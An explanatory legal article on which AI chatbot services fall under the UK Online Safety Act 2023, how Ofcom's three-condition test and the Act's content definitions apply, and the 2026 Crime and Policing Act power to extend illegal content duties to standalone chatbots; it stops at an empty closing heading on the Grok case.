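# AI chatbots outside the UK Online Safety Act, and the February 2026 plan to bring them in

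## The Online Safety Act and the chatbots it did not cover

The *Online Safety Act 2023* is the United Kingdom's main law on illegal and harmful material online. It requires companies that run certain internet services to assess and reduce the risk of those services harming people, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Most of its duties fall on social media companies and search engines. The Act also covers AI chatbots that search the web or let people share what the chatbot has produced. It did not cover chatbots that only answer one person at a time from their own model, and in February 2026 the government promised to bring these in.

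### What the Act is for and when it took effect

The Act became law on 26 October 2023. Its general purpose, set out in section 1, is to make regulated internet services safer for people in the UK. The section names two sources of harm: illegal content and activity, and content harmful to children. The legal duties fall on the provider, the company or person that controls the service. Providers are supposed to design their services to be safe from the start and to protect children to a higher standard than adults, while respecting users' privacy and freedom of expression.

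Very little of this applied at first, because Ofcom had to write guidance and codes before it could enforce the duties. According to the UK government's *Online Safety Act: explainer* (2025), providers had until 16 March 2025 to finish their first assessments of the risk of illegal content, and Ofcom could enforce the illegal content duties from 17 March. The duties to protect children followed on 25 July 2025, according to the UK government's online collection *Online Safety Act*. In the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act*, Woodhouse (2026) expects the Act to be fully implemented by mid-2027. The argument over chatbots therefore began while the original scheme was only partly in place.

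### The three kinds of regulated service

The Act imposes duties on a company only if its product fits one of three definitions of a service. How dangerous the product is matters only if it does.

Under section 3 of the Act, a **user-to-user service** is an internet service on which one user can come across content that another user has created, uploaded or shared there. Familiar examples are social media sites, forums, dating apps and video-sharing sites. A service qualifies if it has a function that allows such sharing, even if nobody has used it, and however small a part of the service the shared content is. Some services are exempt, such as those on which the only user-shared content is email, text messages or live one-to-one voice calls.

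A **search service** is one that is, or includes, a search engine. *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), Ofcom's short guide for the public, describes this as a service that lets people search more than one website or database. Google and Bing are the obvious examples, but a product does not have to look like either of them to qualify. A search box that covers only its own site does not count.

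The remaining kind is a service whose provider, or someone acting for it, publishes **pornographic content**. The provider must use highly effective age checks to keep children out, and Ofcom applies this rule to pornography that a provider publishes through a chatbot. Pornography that users upload falls under the user-to-user rules.

If a product fits more than one definition, its provider has to meet the requirements for each, according to Ofcom's *Overview of regulated services*.

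A user-to-user or search service also needs a link with the UK. It has one if it has a significant number of UK users or treats them as a target market. It can also have one if people in the UK are able to use it and there are reasonable grounds to think that content on it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. The provider itself can be based outside the UK.

### Illegal content and priority offences

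"Illegal content" has a narrower meaning in the Act than in ordinary speech. Under section 59, content is illegal if it is a relevant criminal offence to use the words or images (as with a threat to kill), to possess or view the content (as with images of child sexual abuse), or to publish it (as with an intimate picture of a former partner posted without consent). Material that breaks only the civil law, such as a libel, does not qualify.

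The Act gives more weight to **priority offences**, which Parliament listed in three schedules. The first covers terrorism, the second covers child sexual exploitation and abuse, and the third is a long mixed list that includes fraud, drug and weapon sales, extreme pornography, intimate image abuse and assisting suicide. The Act also covers most other offences if the victim or intended victim is an individual. It excludes a few subjects altogether, including intellectual property and the quality of goods.

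A provider's duties depend on whether an offence is on the priority list. A user-to-user provider must take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering content that amounts to a priority offence, and must minimise the time such content stays up. It must also manage the risk that people use the service to commit or assist a priority offence. For other illegal content, its main duty is to take the content down swiftly once someone reports it or the provider otherwise learns of it. Search providers have parallel duties for the content in their results.

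These rules require proportionate measures, so what a provider must do depends on its size, its capacity and the findings of its own risk assessment. A small forum does not have to build the same systems as a global platform.

### The separate duties to protect children

A second set of duties covers material that is legal but harmful to children. These duties apply only to user-to-user and search services that children are likely to use, and providers of those services must carry out a further risk assessment. The government's explainer divides the material into two tiers. Platforms must keep children away from the first tier, which covers pornography and content that encourages or gives instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must give children only age-appropriate access to the second, which covers bullying, hateful content, serious violence, dangerous stunts and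 taking harmful substances.

The distinction between illegal content and content harmful to children is important for understanding the government's 2026 plan. The government promised to bring all chatbots under the Act's illegal content duties, but it left restrictions on children's use of chatbots to a consultation.

### Codes, fines and court orders

The Act states duties in general terms, and Ofcom fills them in through codes of practice, which set out measures a provider can take to comply. Ofcom consults on a draft, and the code then goes before Parliament. The first codes on illegal content reached Parliament in December 2024 and those on protecting children in April 2025. Revision continues: DCMS's *Updates to the Illegal Content and Protection of Children Codes of Practice* (2026) contains draft amendments that went to the Secretary of State on 16 November 2026. (DCMS is the Department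 for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport.)

Ofcom can fine a provider that fails in its duties. Schedule 13 to the Act sets the maximum fine at £18 million or 10% of the provider's qualifying worldwide revenue for its last full accounting year, whichever is greater. The 10% figure is greater once revenue passes £180 million, and for the largest technology companies it would be billions of pounds. Where Ofcom holds several companies in a group jointly liable, it calculates the 10% from the revenue of the whole group. Any actual fine has to be proportionate to the failure. Woodhouse notes that Ofcom has fined platforms that failed to protect users from illegal content and pornography. Senior managers can also face criminal charges in some circumstances, for example if they fail to ensure that the company answers Ofcom's demands for information.

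In the worst cases, Ofcom can ask a court for orders against the businesses a service relies on, which can be effective even when the provider ignores Ofcom. One type requires payment companies or advertisers to stop dealing with the service. If that has not been enough to prevent significant harm in the UK, or probably would not be, Ofcom can apply for an access restriction order under section 146 of the Act, which requires internet providers or app stores to impede UK users' access to the service. Only a court can make this order. It must find the order appropriate for preventing significant harm and proportionate to the risk, and it must weigh the rights of the provider, the businesses that would carry out the order and the service's UK users.

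All these penalties presuppose a regulated service. Ofcom cannot fine a company for breaching an illegal content duty that the company does not have.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that predicts what text comes next. Its developer trains it by adjusting billions of internal numbers using an enormous body of text. When a user types a message, the chatbot's software feeds the model the conversation so far, usually with standing instructions from the provider. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. In this basic form, the software does not look anything up. The reply comes from patterns the model learned in training and from what the user typed, and it is usually new text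 that no person wrote or uploaded. Providers then add features around the model. With web search, the software sends a query to a search engine and adds passages from the results to the model's input, so the model can use them in its answer. Sharing features require no change to the model, and may include a button that turns a conversation into a public link, a group chat that several people can join, or a gallery of chatbot characters made by other users.

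The Act's definitions cover those added features, so two chatbots can run on the same model and give the same answer to the same question while only one of their providers has duties under the Act.

### The gap

The Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, covered services that let users share content with each other, services that search several websites, and services that publish pornography. If a chatbot did none of these things and only answered a user from its own model, its provider had no duties under the Act, even if a reply contained material that would count as illegal on a social media site.

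Ofcom published essentially this test in its December 2025 guide, and added that any change to its powers was for government and Parliament to decide. Two ministers took the same view of the law in March 2026. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026) described the Act's application to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) as "uneven". It identified the unregulated services as those that draw only on their underlying model and have no function for sharing content.

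### From the announcement to the power

The government moved after an international outcry over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which people had used to make sexualised fake images, as DW's *UK targets all AI chatbots after Grok uproar* (2026) reported. The main dates are these:

- **15–16 February 2026.** The government published a press release on the 15th, ahead of a speech by the Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, on the 16th. It promised to make all chatbot providers meet the Act's illegal content duties.
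- **2 March 2026.** Ministers tabled an amendment in the House of Lords to the Crime and Policing Bill, a large criminal justice bill already well on its way through Parliament.
- **29 April 2026.** The bill received Royal Assent, the formal step that turns a bill into an Act. It added section 216A to the Online Safety Act, which lets ministers amend the Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content.
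- **31 December 2026.** Ministers must by this date give Parliament a report on their progress towards using the power, unless they have already laid draft regulations.

The February announcement was a commitment to change the law, but its wording made it easy to miss that the law had not yet changed. The UK government's *PM: "No platform gets a free pass"* (2026) referred to closing loopholes that same day. Only the notes at the end explained that the government planned to amend a bill, which would allow it to require chatbots outside the Act to protect users from illegal content. The morning after the speech, providers outside the Act still had no duties under it.

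The April legislation changed the law but did not fully deliver what was promised. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026: overarching factsheet* (2026) describes the measure as a power to make regulations, which are law that a minister makes under an Act. Both Houses of Parliament must approve these regulations in draft. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026), a news report from the day of Royal Assent, said chatbots were "set to be" brought under the illegal content rules. Until regulations take effect, section 216A places no duties on providers of standalone chatbots.

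Responsibility for the next step has since moved between ministers. The factsheet gives the power to the Technology Secretary, who in February was Liz Kendall. By September, Hansard's *Online Safety* (2026) records Lisa Nandy, Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, setting out the government's plans for protecting children online. The change of department has no legal effect on the power, which belongs to "the Secretary of State". The December deadline in section 249 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* binds whoever holds the office, but it requires only a progress report, which a minister could deliver without having drafted any regulations.

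## Which chatbot services fell inside the Act and which fell outside

Ofcom's test for chatbots has three conditions, and a chatbot is outside the Act only if it meets all of them. Ofcom set them out in the explainer it published on 18 December 2025. The chatbot must:

1. let people interact only with the chatbot itself, and with no other users;
2. not search multiple websites or databases when it answers; and
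3. be unable to generate pornographic content.

The conditions match the Act's three definitions of a regulated service. The third comes from Part 5, which covers pornography that a provider publishes.

A provider that fails either of the first two conditions must meet the illegal content duties and, if children are likely to use the service, the duties to protect children. A provider that fails only the third just has to check its users' ages and record how it does so.

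In its overview of regulated services, Ofcom leaves each company to work out whether the Act covers its product.

### How Ofcom arrived at the test

Ofcom first explained how the Act applied to chatbots on 8 November 2024, in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots*. It was responding to the death of a teenager in the United States who had grown close to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. It was also responding to users of a chatbot platform who had made "virtual clones" of real people and dead children, including the British teenagers Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

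In the letter, Ofcom reminded companies what the Act already covered. It listed chatbots that several people can use together, sites where users publish chatbots for others, AI tools that return live results from the web, and tools that can generate pornography. It urged the providers to prepare for their duties, the first of which were about to take effect. It did not list the chatbots that the Act left out.

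A year later, ChatGPT's position under the Act was still unclear. Figueiredo (2025), in *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law*, reported for the news service MLex on 11 November that Ofcom had admitted that chatbots such as ChatGPT occupied a grey area. Mark Bunting, a senior Ofcom official, described the regulator's approach as "case by case". By Ofcom's figures, ChatGPT had reached 12% of UK adult internet users in September 2024, more than any other generative AI service.

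"Case by case" is a defensible answer for a product like ChatGPT, which can answer one question from its model and the next from the web, but it gives a company little help in planning. The December explainer was more useful because it listed what a chatbot must lack to fall outside the Act. The law firm RPC welcomed the clarity in *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) and concluded that many standalone chatbots were outside the regime.

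Ofcom (2026) repeated the conditions on 3 February 2026, during the controversy over Grok. It added that chatbots meeting them were "not subject to regulation at all", and that even a chatbot inside the Act may produce replies that the Act does not cover.

The definitions of the three services stayed the same, but the emphasis changed. *Grokking the Online Safety Act* (Rei-Anderson, 2026), an analysis by a law lecturer at Edinburgh Napier University, found the 2024 letter notably more expansive in tone than the 2026 announcement. In 2024 Ofcom was telling companies that they might have duties, and by 2026 it was explaining to the public why it could not act against some of them.

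### Contact with other users

The first condition comes from the definition of a user-to-user service in section 3 of the Act. Because a chatbot conversation looks like an exchange between two parties, it matters whether the chatbot counts as a "user", and usually it does not. Ofcom explains that a bot is a user only if it interacts with user-generated content and someone other than the provider controls it. A bot that a member of a social network sets up to reply to other people's posts is a user, but a company's own assistant answering a customer is not. A companion chatbot can therefore have intimate conversations with one person for years without becoming a user-to-user service.

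A chatbot service that would otherwise fall outside the Act falls inside it if users can share content with each other on the service. Ofcom's open letter gives the example of a group chat in which several people talk to a chatbot at once. A public gallery of images that users have generated has the same effect.

Shared links probably count too, at least where the provider hosts the shared conversation on its own site. Section 227 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* treats people as users whether or not they have registered, so a stranger who opens the link could be "another user". If someone instead pastes a chatbot's answer into a social network, the duties fall on the social network's provider, because other people encounter the text there. Ofcom has consistently said that AI-generated material on such a site gets the same treatment as material made by a person.

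The user does not have to intend the sharing. *Chatbots And The UK's Online Safety Act* (2026), a May analysis by the law firm Winston Taylor, discusses Meta AI. Meta had made users' conversations with it public, and the firm thought other users could encounter that content, which would satisfy the definition. The firm contrasted this with Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion. Nobody else meets the companion or reads the chat, so the firm compared it to a single-player video game.

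Sites where users build chatbots for each other are harder to classify in full. Ofcom claimed in its letter that a site with a library of user-made chatbots is a user-to-user service, and Winston Taylor reached the same view of GirlfriendGPT, which lets users share characters. Ofcom also claimed that everything those chatbots produce is user-generated content. Rei-Anderson doubts this second claim, because another user cannot encounter a reply that stays inside one person's private chat. If Rei-Anderson is right, the site can still be inside the Act, but its duties would cover much less of what happens on it.

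A service is exempt if users can communicate only by posting comments, reviews or reactions on the provider's own content, so product reviews do not make an ordinary online shop a user-to-user service. Adding a chatbot to the shop should not remove the exemption. EdLaw's *Schedule 1 — exempt services*, an online copy of that part of the Act, shows that "provider content" includes content published through the provider's own automated tool. Ofcom does, however, give a customer forum as an example of a peripheral part of a company's website that can come within the regime.

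### Searching more than one site

The second condition comes from section 229, which treats a service as a search engine if it searches at least two websites or databases. Ofcom classes the flight-comparison site Skyscanner as a search service because it queries airlines' websites and displays the results. A travel chatbot that did the same would presumably count too, as would a research assistant that searched a few journal databases.

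Ofcom treats a standalone AI tool as a search service if, for example, someone asks it about their health and it returns live results from advice websites and patient forums. Rei-Anderson notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity have been able to search the web for some time. If Ofcom's reading is right, some of the most widely used assistants were already inside the Act when the government promised in February 2026 to bring chatbots in.

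There are two legal doubts about this reading, and the more serious one concerns control. Under section 229, a service does not "include" a search engine if the person who controls the search engine does not control the rest of the service. A chatbot company that has no search engine and sends its users' questions to another company's could argue that the other company controls the search engine and that it is only a customer. Winston Taylor regards the point as crucial but left it open.

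A chatbot company that relies on another company's search index may still be running a search engine under the *Online Safety Act 2023*. The Act describes a search engine's operations as those that enable users to make search requests and those that generate responses to them. A chatbot company arguably does both, because its software accepts the question and writes the answer. Ofcom also treats DuckDuckGo and Ecosia as search services, although it describes services of this type as buying their index from a larger search company. However, DuckDuckGo presents itself as a search engine, and a chatbot may search for only some of its answers. An enforcement case would probably be needed to settle the question.

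The other doubt concerns the Act's definition of "search results" as content presented in response to a user's search request. When a person asks a chatbot a question, the software may start a search and generate the search terms itself. Rei-Anderson thinks it unclear whether the content it retrieves then qualifies as search results. The answer affects which material the duties cover more than whether the service is a search service, but a provider with no regulated search results would have few search duties.

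### Pornography, and why this condition brings so little

Part 5 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers one-to-one exchanges with a machine, which the rest of the Act largely does not. Under section 79, a service counts as publishing or displaying pornographic content even when an automated tool generates it in response to one user's prompt and only that user sees it, however briefly. Under section 226, whoever makes the tool available has control over what it generates, so the company cannot easily argue that the user was the real publisher.

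The definition in Part 5 excludes content that consists only of words, or of words with emojis or a GIF that is not itself pornographic. A companion app can therefore write explicit sexual role-play without triggering the age-check duty, as long as it produces no pornographic images, video or audio. Ofcom's summary of the test, that a chatbot "cannot generate pornographic content", is broader than the statute because it omits this exception.

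It is also about capability. In Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025), a tool designed to make pornography is plainly in scope. Providers of other tools should find out whether theirs could make it anyway. If so, they can take the tool out of scope by adding safeguards, such as:

- blocking prompts that contain certain words;
- running software that detects pornographic output before the user sees it;
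- removing pornography from the training data.

Ofcom also suggests red teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. The safeguards have to work, and a ban on pornography in the terms of service is not enough. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, likewise read the guidance as giving providers a way to fall outside Part 5.

The Act is a little less clear than the guidance about tools that could generate pornography but never have. Section 80 applies where pornographic content "is published or displayed" on a service. The definition of a user-to-user service expressly includes one whose sharing function nobody has used, but sections 79 to 81 have no equivalent provision for a tool that has never generated pornography. A provider might argue that such a tool is therefore not covered, though if it had many users, it would be hard to show that none of them had ever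 generated pornography with it.

Part 5 requires age checks that are stronger than a box people tick to confirm they are 18. The provider must also keep a written record of its methods and of how it considered users' privacy, and publish a summary. These duties have applied since 17 January 2025. They do not require a provider to assess the risk of illegal content or to stop an adult from generating an illegal image.

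For example, on 15 January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into Novi Ltd over joi.com, a site offering AI companions. Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026), still showed the investigation as open in June. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) says the service had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK. The case is about whether children could reach pornography on the site, and under Part 5 Ofcom could not ask what else the companions had told their users.

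A service with a small user base can still fall under Part 5. Part 5 can apply to any service with a significant number of UK users, and Ofcom's guidance interprets "significant" as a number that is material for that kind of service, which need not be large.

### The test applied to particular services

The table below shows how the Act applied to eight types of service before any regulations under section 216A. The named products are examples, and their features are given as lawyers and researchers described them in 2026.

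| Service | Result | Reason | Do lawyers disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion app with no sharing, such as Replika | Outside | Nobody else can encounter the companion or the chat. If the app can make pornographic images, video or audio, it needs age checks. | Not on the main point |
| Assistant with live web search, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity | Inside, as a search service, on Ofcom's reading | It searches several websites for its answers. | Yes, over who controls the search engine and whether the user makes the search request |
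| Site where users publish their own chatbots, such as GirlfriendGPT | Inside, as a user-to-user service | One user can encounter a chatbot that another user made. | Yes, over whether replies in private chats are user-generated content |
| Grok inside X | Inside, as part of a user-to-user service | X users can post what Grok makes, and others can see it. | Not on whether the service is in scope |
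| Grok as a separate app | Inside for age checks if it can make pornography | Part 5 covers images made for one user. | Yes, see below |
| Image generator with a public gallery | Inside, as a user-to-user service | Users can see each other's images. | No clear dispute |
| Shop's customer-service bot | Normally outside | It answers one customer and searches only the shop's own site. | No clear dispute |
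| Assistant for a company's own staff | Outside | The Act exempts internal business tools that only a closed group can use. | No clear dispute |

Grok appears twice because people could use it through two services. Another law firm, Simmons & Simmons, considered the version inside X clearly in scope, since X is a social network and people could post Grok's images there (*Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, 2026).

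Lawyers read Ofcom's position on the separate app differently. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, from the law firm CMS, took Ofcom to have found that xAI's service was outside the Act because it had no user-to-user or search element. Ofcom itself said only that it could not investigate the standalone app's creation of illegal images, and it was still considering whether to investigate the app's age checks. Rei-Anderson had no doubt that the pornography duties applied, because xAI's terms allowed users to generate such material. CMS's summary therefore goes too far if it means that the Act did not apply to the app at all. If the app searched the live web, it would also be a search service under Ofcom's own approach, whether or not the Act covered the images it created.

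The shop's bot is the easiest case, but even it could meet section 229's definition of a search engine if the wording is read literally. A bot that consulted the shop's product catalogue and a separate database of delivery records would be searching more than one database. Ofcom seems unlikely to pursue a retailer on that basis. A bot that compared prices across rival shops' websites would fit the definition much more naturally.

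Small design changes can bring a service within the Act or take it outside. The companion app in the first row would become a user-to-user service if its provider added a page where users could publish their favourite characters. If the provider instead let the companion look up the news, the app would become a search service on Ofcom's reading. An app with both features could be a combined service under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, with the duties of both kinds. Without either feature, it would be outside the Act. The companion may be talking to the same people about the same things in all four cases. A recipe assistant with a public gallery of users' dishes would be inside the Act.

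### The European Union's treatment of ChatGPT

The European Union faced the same classification problem under its Digital Services Act (DSA). On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). This is the DSA's strictest tier for search, for services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing and reducing the risks that the service poses through illegal content and through its effects on children, mental well-being and elections.

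The EU also had to decide whether ChatGPT was a search engine or a platform. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), a paper from the research organisation The Future Society, had proposed treating it as a hybrid. The Commission also used the word "hybrid", as Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reported, but held that ChatGPT qualified as a search engine because it can respond to users' prompts and queries, including by searching the web. A Commission source cited in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is. So the EU, like Ofcom, classified the chatbot by the features around it.

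The UK Act defines a search engine more broadly than the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the DSA requires a search engine to let users search, in principle, all websites. The UK Act requires only that users can search more than one. The UK duties also have no 45-million-user threshold and apply without the regulator first naming the service. On the Act's wording, there was therefore a strong case that it covered ChatGPT's search function well before the EU formally designated the product by name.

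The designation does not settle how ChatGPT is treated when it answers without searching. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, and Vermeulen and Lemoine stress that these are only some of its users there. The Commission does not appear to have separated the product's functions in its decision. Vermeulen and Lemoine see an argument that the chat function is a "related system" of the search engine, which would require OpenAI to assess its risks too. They expect this to be resolved only as the Commission supervises the company. This argument would not cover a chatbot that never searches, because it would have no search engine for the chat function to be related to.

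## Why a reply shown to one user was not regulated content

The illegal content duties apply only to certain kinds of content, which the Act defines separately from the kinds of service it regulates. A company could therefore run a service that Ofcom regulates and still have no duty to prevent or remove an illegal reply that its chatbot gave to one person.

### User-generated content needs another user

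For user-to-user services, section 59(14)(a) of the *Online Safety Act 2023* limits "illegal content" to "regulated user-generated content". Section 55 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* supplies the meaning of that phrase. Content is user-generated only if:

- a user generates it on the service, or uploads or shares it there; and
- another user may encounter it by means of the service.

The word "regulated" then removes news publishers' content and a few other kinds, such as emails.

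An ordinary chatbot conversation is not regulated content because no other user can encounter it through the service. A conversation in a public feed would qualify even if no one had opened it, because other users could reach it there. If someone emails a friend a screenshot of a reply, the friend has not encountered it through the chatbot service.

One sharing function is enough to bring a whole service under the Act, but section 55 applies to each item of content separately, so a companion app's public gallery of characters does not make its users' private chats user-generated content.

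### Search content needs a search request

Content can fall under the rules for search services even if no other user can see it. Section 57 of the Act defines search content as content that people may encounter in search results or by interacting with them, for example by clicking a link. Search results are content that the search engine presents to a user in response to their search request. The request can be text, images or speech, so a question typed to a chatbot could be one.

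Section 59(14)(a) does not apply to search content. If a chatbot's answer counts as search content, it can be illegal content even if only one person sees it. The same answer from a chatbot that did not search would fall outside the definition of illegal content.

Section 57 excludes paid advertisements, content on recognised news publishers' websites, and complete copies of their articles. A chatbot's paraphrase of a news article fits none of these exceptions, so as the section is worded, it could be regulated content even when the article itself is not.

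### What the Act says about bots

Under section 55, content that a user generates, uploads or shares using an automated tool counts as the user's own. A company's own chatbot is not a user, because the company controls it.

Under section 59(12), content can amount to an offence even if a bot generated it. Many offences depend on what a person knew or meant, and section 192 sets out how providers must judge this. A provider must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of the offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed. For content from a bot, the provider applies this test to the person who controls the bot, if it knows who that is, or otherwise to the person it may assume controls it.

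Winston Taylor thought the Act did not expressly settle whether a chatbot's actions could be attributed to its provider or its user. That understates section 192, which at least points to whoever controls the bot, but the firm was right that the problem remains. Someone who writes fixed rules for a bot chooses its words, whereas a company that runs a language model usually has not chosen the words of a particular reply and may not have foreseen them.

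The difficulty is smaller for images that are illegal to possess. *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?*, by the internet lawyer Graham Smith, quotes draft Ofcom guidance that providers should treat an indecent image of a child made with generative AI as illegal content. The provider does not need to work out what the software's owner intended. The offence of encouraging suicide, however, requires an intention to encourage or assist it. A chatbot could produce words that would be criminal if a person wrote them with that intention, but the provider might find nobody who had it.

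### One reply in three settings

Suppose an app has a chatbot, group chats and web search. Its chatbot writes a paragraph recommending an investment scheme that will supposedly double savers' money within a year. The scheme does not exist, and fraud is a priority offence.

As long as a chatbot's reply stays in a private chat and comes only from the model, it is not user-generated content, so the provider has no duty under section 10 to stop the user from seeing it or to delete it after learning about it. The provider still has to run a reporting system and meet its other duties for the rest of the service.

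A duty in section 10 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* may still cover the private chat. It requires providers to manage the risk of people using the service to commit or facilitate a priority offence, which they can do without showing anything to another user. If a fraudster asked the chatbot to write a sales pitch for a fake investment scheme, the provider arguably has to address that risk. But if the model invented the same scheme when a saver asked where to put some money, it is hard to identify anyone committing fraud. Winston Taylor accepted that a provider's own chatbot might belong in its risk assessment, but questioned whether the provider would then have to act on any content.

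If the user posts the paragraph to a group chat on the app, other users can encounter it there, so it becomes user-generated content. Smith notes that the provider then has the same duties as if the user had written it. If the provider has reasonable grounds to infer fraud, the paragraph is priority illegal content, and the duties to prevent people from encountering such content and to take it down apply. Section 7 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* also lists duties to let people report content, run a complaints procedure, protect free expression and privacy, and keep records. Intent is easier to judge too, because a person chose to post the paragraph. A user who knew the scheme was fake is in a different position from one who believed the chatbot and wanted to share a tip.

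The answer could change again if the chatbot itself took part in the group. If a member asked it for investment advice, the member arguably applied the tool, so the reply would count as the member's content. Winston Taylor emphasised that this rule depends on who applies a tool, not who controls it. If the provider had set the chatbot to post without a prompt, no user would have applied it. The post would then be the provider's own content, outside the duties about illegal content, even though the whole group could read it.

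A minister did not make this distinction when answering in the House of Lords on 4 November 2025. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records the minister saying that services within the Act, including those deploying chatbots, had to prevent users from encountering illegal suicide and self-harm content, whether AI or humans created it. That is correct for AI content that users share with each other, but too broad for what a provider's own chatbot tells someone in private, unless the reply is search content.

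In the third setting, the chatbot searches the web and writes the paragraph as a summary of several sites promoting the scheme. The app is a combined service, so the search duties replace the user-to-user duties for its search content. Section 26 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires the provider to assess the risk of users encountering illegal search content, taking into account how the service indexes, organises and presents its results. Section 24 also lists duties about illegal content, reporting and complaints. All of these duties apply even if only one user reads the summary. But section 26 does not require a search provider to assess the wider risk of people using its service to commit offences.

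Whether the chatbot's summary is search content depends on how much of the chatbot's work counts as search. Rei-Anderson thought that the regulated content was, at most, what the chatbot finds, and concluded that the duties would not cover what the model generates. Winston Taylor pointed out that the definition of search results is not limited to copies of other people's material. Smith also thought that the AI-driven parts of a regulated search service were in scope.

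The Act's wording supports the broader reading. It covers content that a search engine presents in response to a search request, whoever wrote it, and the Act's description of a search engine's operations includes generating responses. But the user has to have made a search request. Asking which investment schemes are paying well probably counts, even if the software chooses the search terms, while asking for a poem probably doesn't, even if the software looks up a fact for it. An answer can also mix retrieved material with material from the model's training, and on Rei-Anderson's reading the provider would have duties only for the retrieved part.

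Intent is a problem here too. The fraudsters' website is plainly part of a fraud, so a link to it would lead the user to illegal content. But the summary is text from a bot, and under section 192 the provider must consider the intent of the person who controls that bot. The provider could argue that it had no dishonest purpose and that its summary repeated a fraud but was not itself a fraud. It would be strange if the Act covered the fraudulent page but not a chatbot's faithful paraphrase of it, though the wording allows the argument.

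### Chatbots that users make for each other

Ofcom and its critics disagree most directly about sites such as Character.AI, where one user creates a chatbot character and others talk to it. The character's name, picture and description are user-generated content if other users can see them. Ofcom's 2024 letter claimed that everything the character produces is user-generated content too, which its critics dispute. The law firm Wiggin repeated Ofcom's claim and thought the letter left "no room for doubt" that generative AI systems and chatbot tools were within the Act.

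Rei-Anderson objected that no other user can encounter a reply in a private chat. A note to Ofcom's letter includes the requirement that other users can encounter the content, but the letter does not explain how a private reply meets that requirement.

Ofcom could explain this by saying that the user who creates a character generates the character's replies. Suppose Alice makes a character and Ben talks to it. If Alice generates the replies through the character she set up, Ben is "another user", and the replies are user-generated content even though only he sees them. If Ben generates them by typing prompts, nobody else can encounter them, and Rei-Anderson is right.

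Alice could be treated as the author because section 55 covers content a user generates through an automated tool "applied by the user", and she chose the character's personality and released it for others to use. But she did not ask the question and may know nothing about the conversation, so it is at least as natural to say that Ben applied the tool.

Ofcom could instead argue that the character is itself a user, so that Ben is encountering another user's content. A bot can count as a user only if the provider does not control it and its functions include interacting with user-generated content. Alice wrote the character, but the provider runs the model behind it and can add standing instructions, filter its replies or remove it. Ben's private messages are user-generated content only if another user can encounter them, and the only other possible user is the bot. Ofcom would therefore have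 to assume that the bot was a user in order to prove it, unless it could rely on other content, such as Alice's description of the character.

Ofcom's reading is therefore possible, but section 55 does not clearly support a claim about "any" output. The disagreement matters most when a character looks harmless. The provider has to deal with an illegal public description on either reading, but only Ofcom's reading extends the provider's illegal content duties to what the character tells people in private.

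In its December 2025 explainer, Ofcom acknowledged that the Act did not cover everything chatbots produce. But it did not withdraw its claim about user-made chatbots, and it referred readers to the 2024 letter for more detail.

### Why naming the providers would not have been enough

The government mostly described the gap as one of services missing from the Act. Its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), published on 2 March, attributed unregulated chatbots' position outside the Act to "certain technicalities of the way that the service operates". Adding those services to the Act would not, by itself, have covered their replies.

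If ministers had added every standalone chatbot to the definition of a regulated user-to-user service and changed nothing else, providers would have had to look for illegal content, but section 59(14)(a) would have limited the search to regulated user-generated content. A chatbot with no sharing function has no such content, so its provider could have correctly reported in its risk assessment that there was no risk of illegal content as the Act defines it, however bad the chatbot's replies were. Providers would still have had a duty concerning people using the service to commit priority offences. Classifying the chatbots as search services would have avoided section 59(14)(a), but a chatbot that never searches has no search results to regulate.

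Section 216A, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* added, defines "illegal AI-generated content" as illegal content that is AI-generated, disregarding section 59(14)(a). The remaining test is whether the words, images or sounds amount to a relevant offence, so a reply in a private chat can qualify even if no user generated it and no one else could see it. Section 216A makes the same exception in its definitions of AI-generated terrorism content and AI-generated CSEA content (content that amounts to a child sexual exploitation or abuse offence).

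This exception determines what ministers can regulate but does not itself extend any provider's duties. Section 59(14)(a) still applies to user-to-user services until regulations change its effect. Those regulations could also cover services already inside the Act, because an internet service counts as an "AI service" if any part of it can generate AI content. A social network could then have duties for its chatbot's private replies as well as for its users' posts.

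The content would still have to amount to an offence. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) records the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones asking ministers on 18 March to commit to removing the requirement to prove human intent for AI-generated content. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* did not remove that requirement, but it lets ministers amend any provision of the Online Safety Act that mentions a bot, including the test in section 192. If they leave that test unchanged, a provider could accept that its duties cover private replies and still argue that a reply encouraging suicide was not illegal because nobody had intended it.

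## The Grok case and the February 2026 announcement

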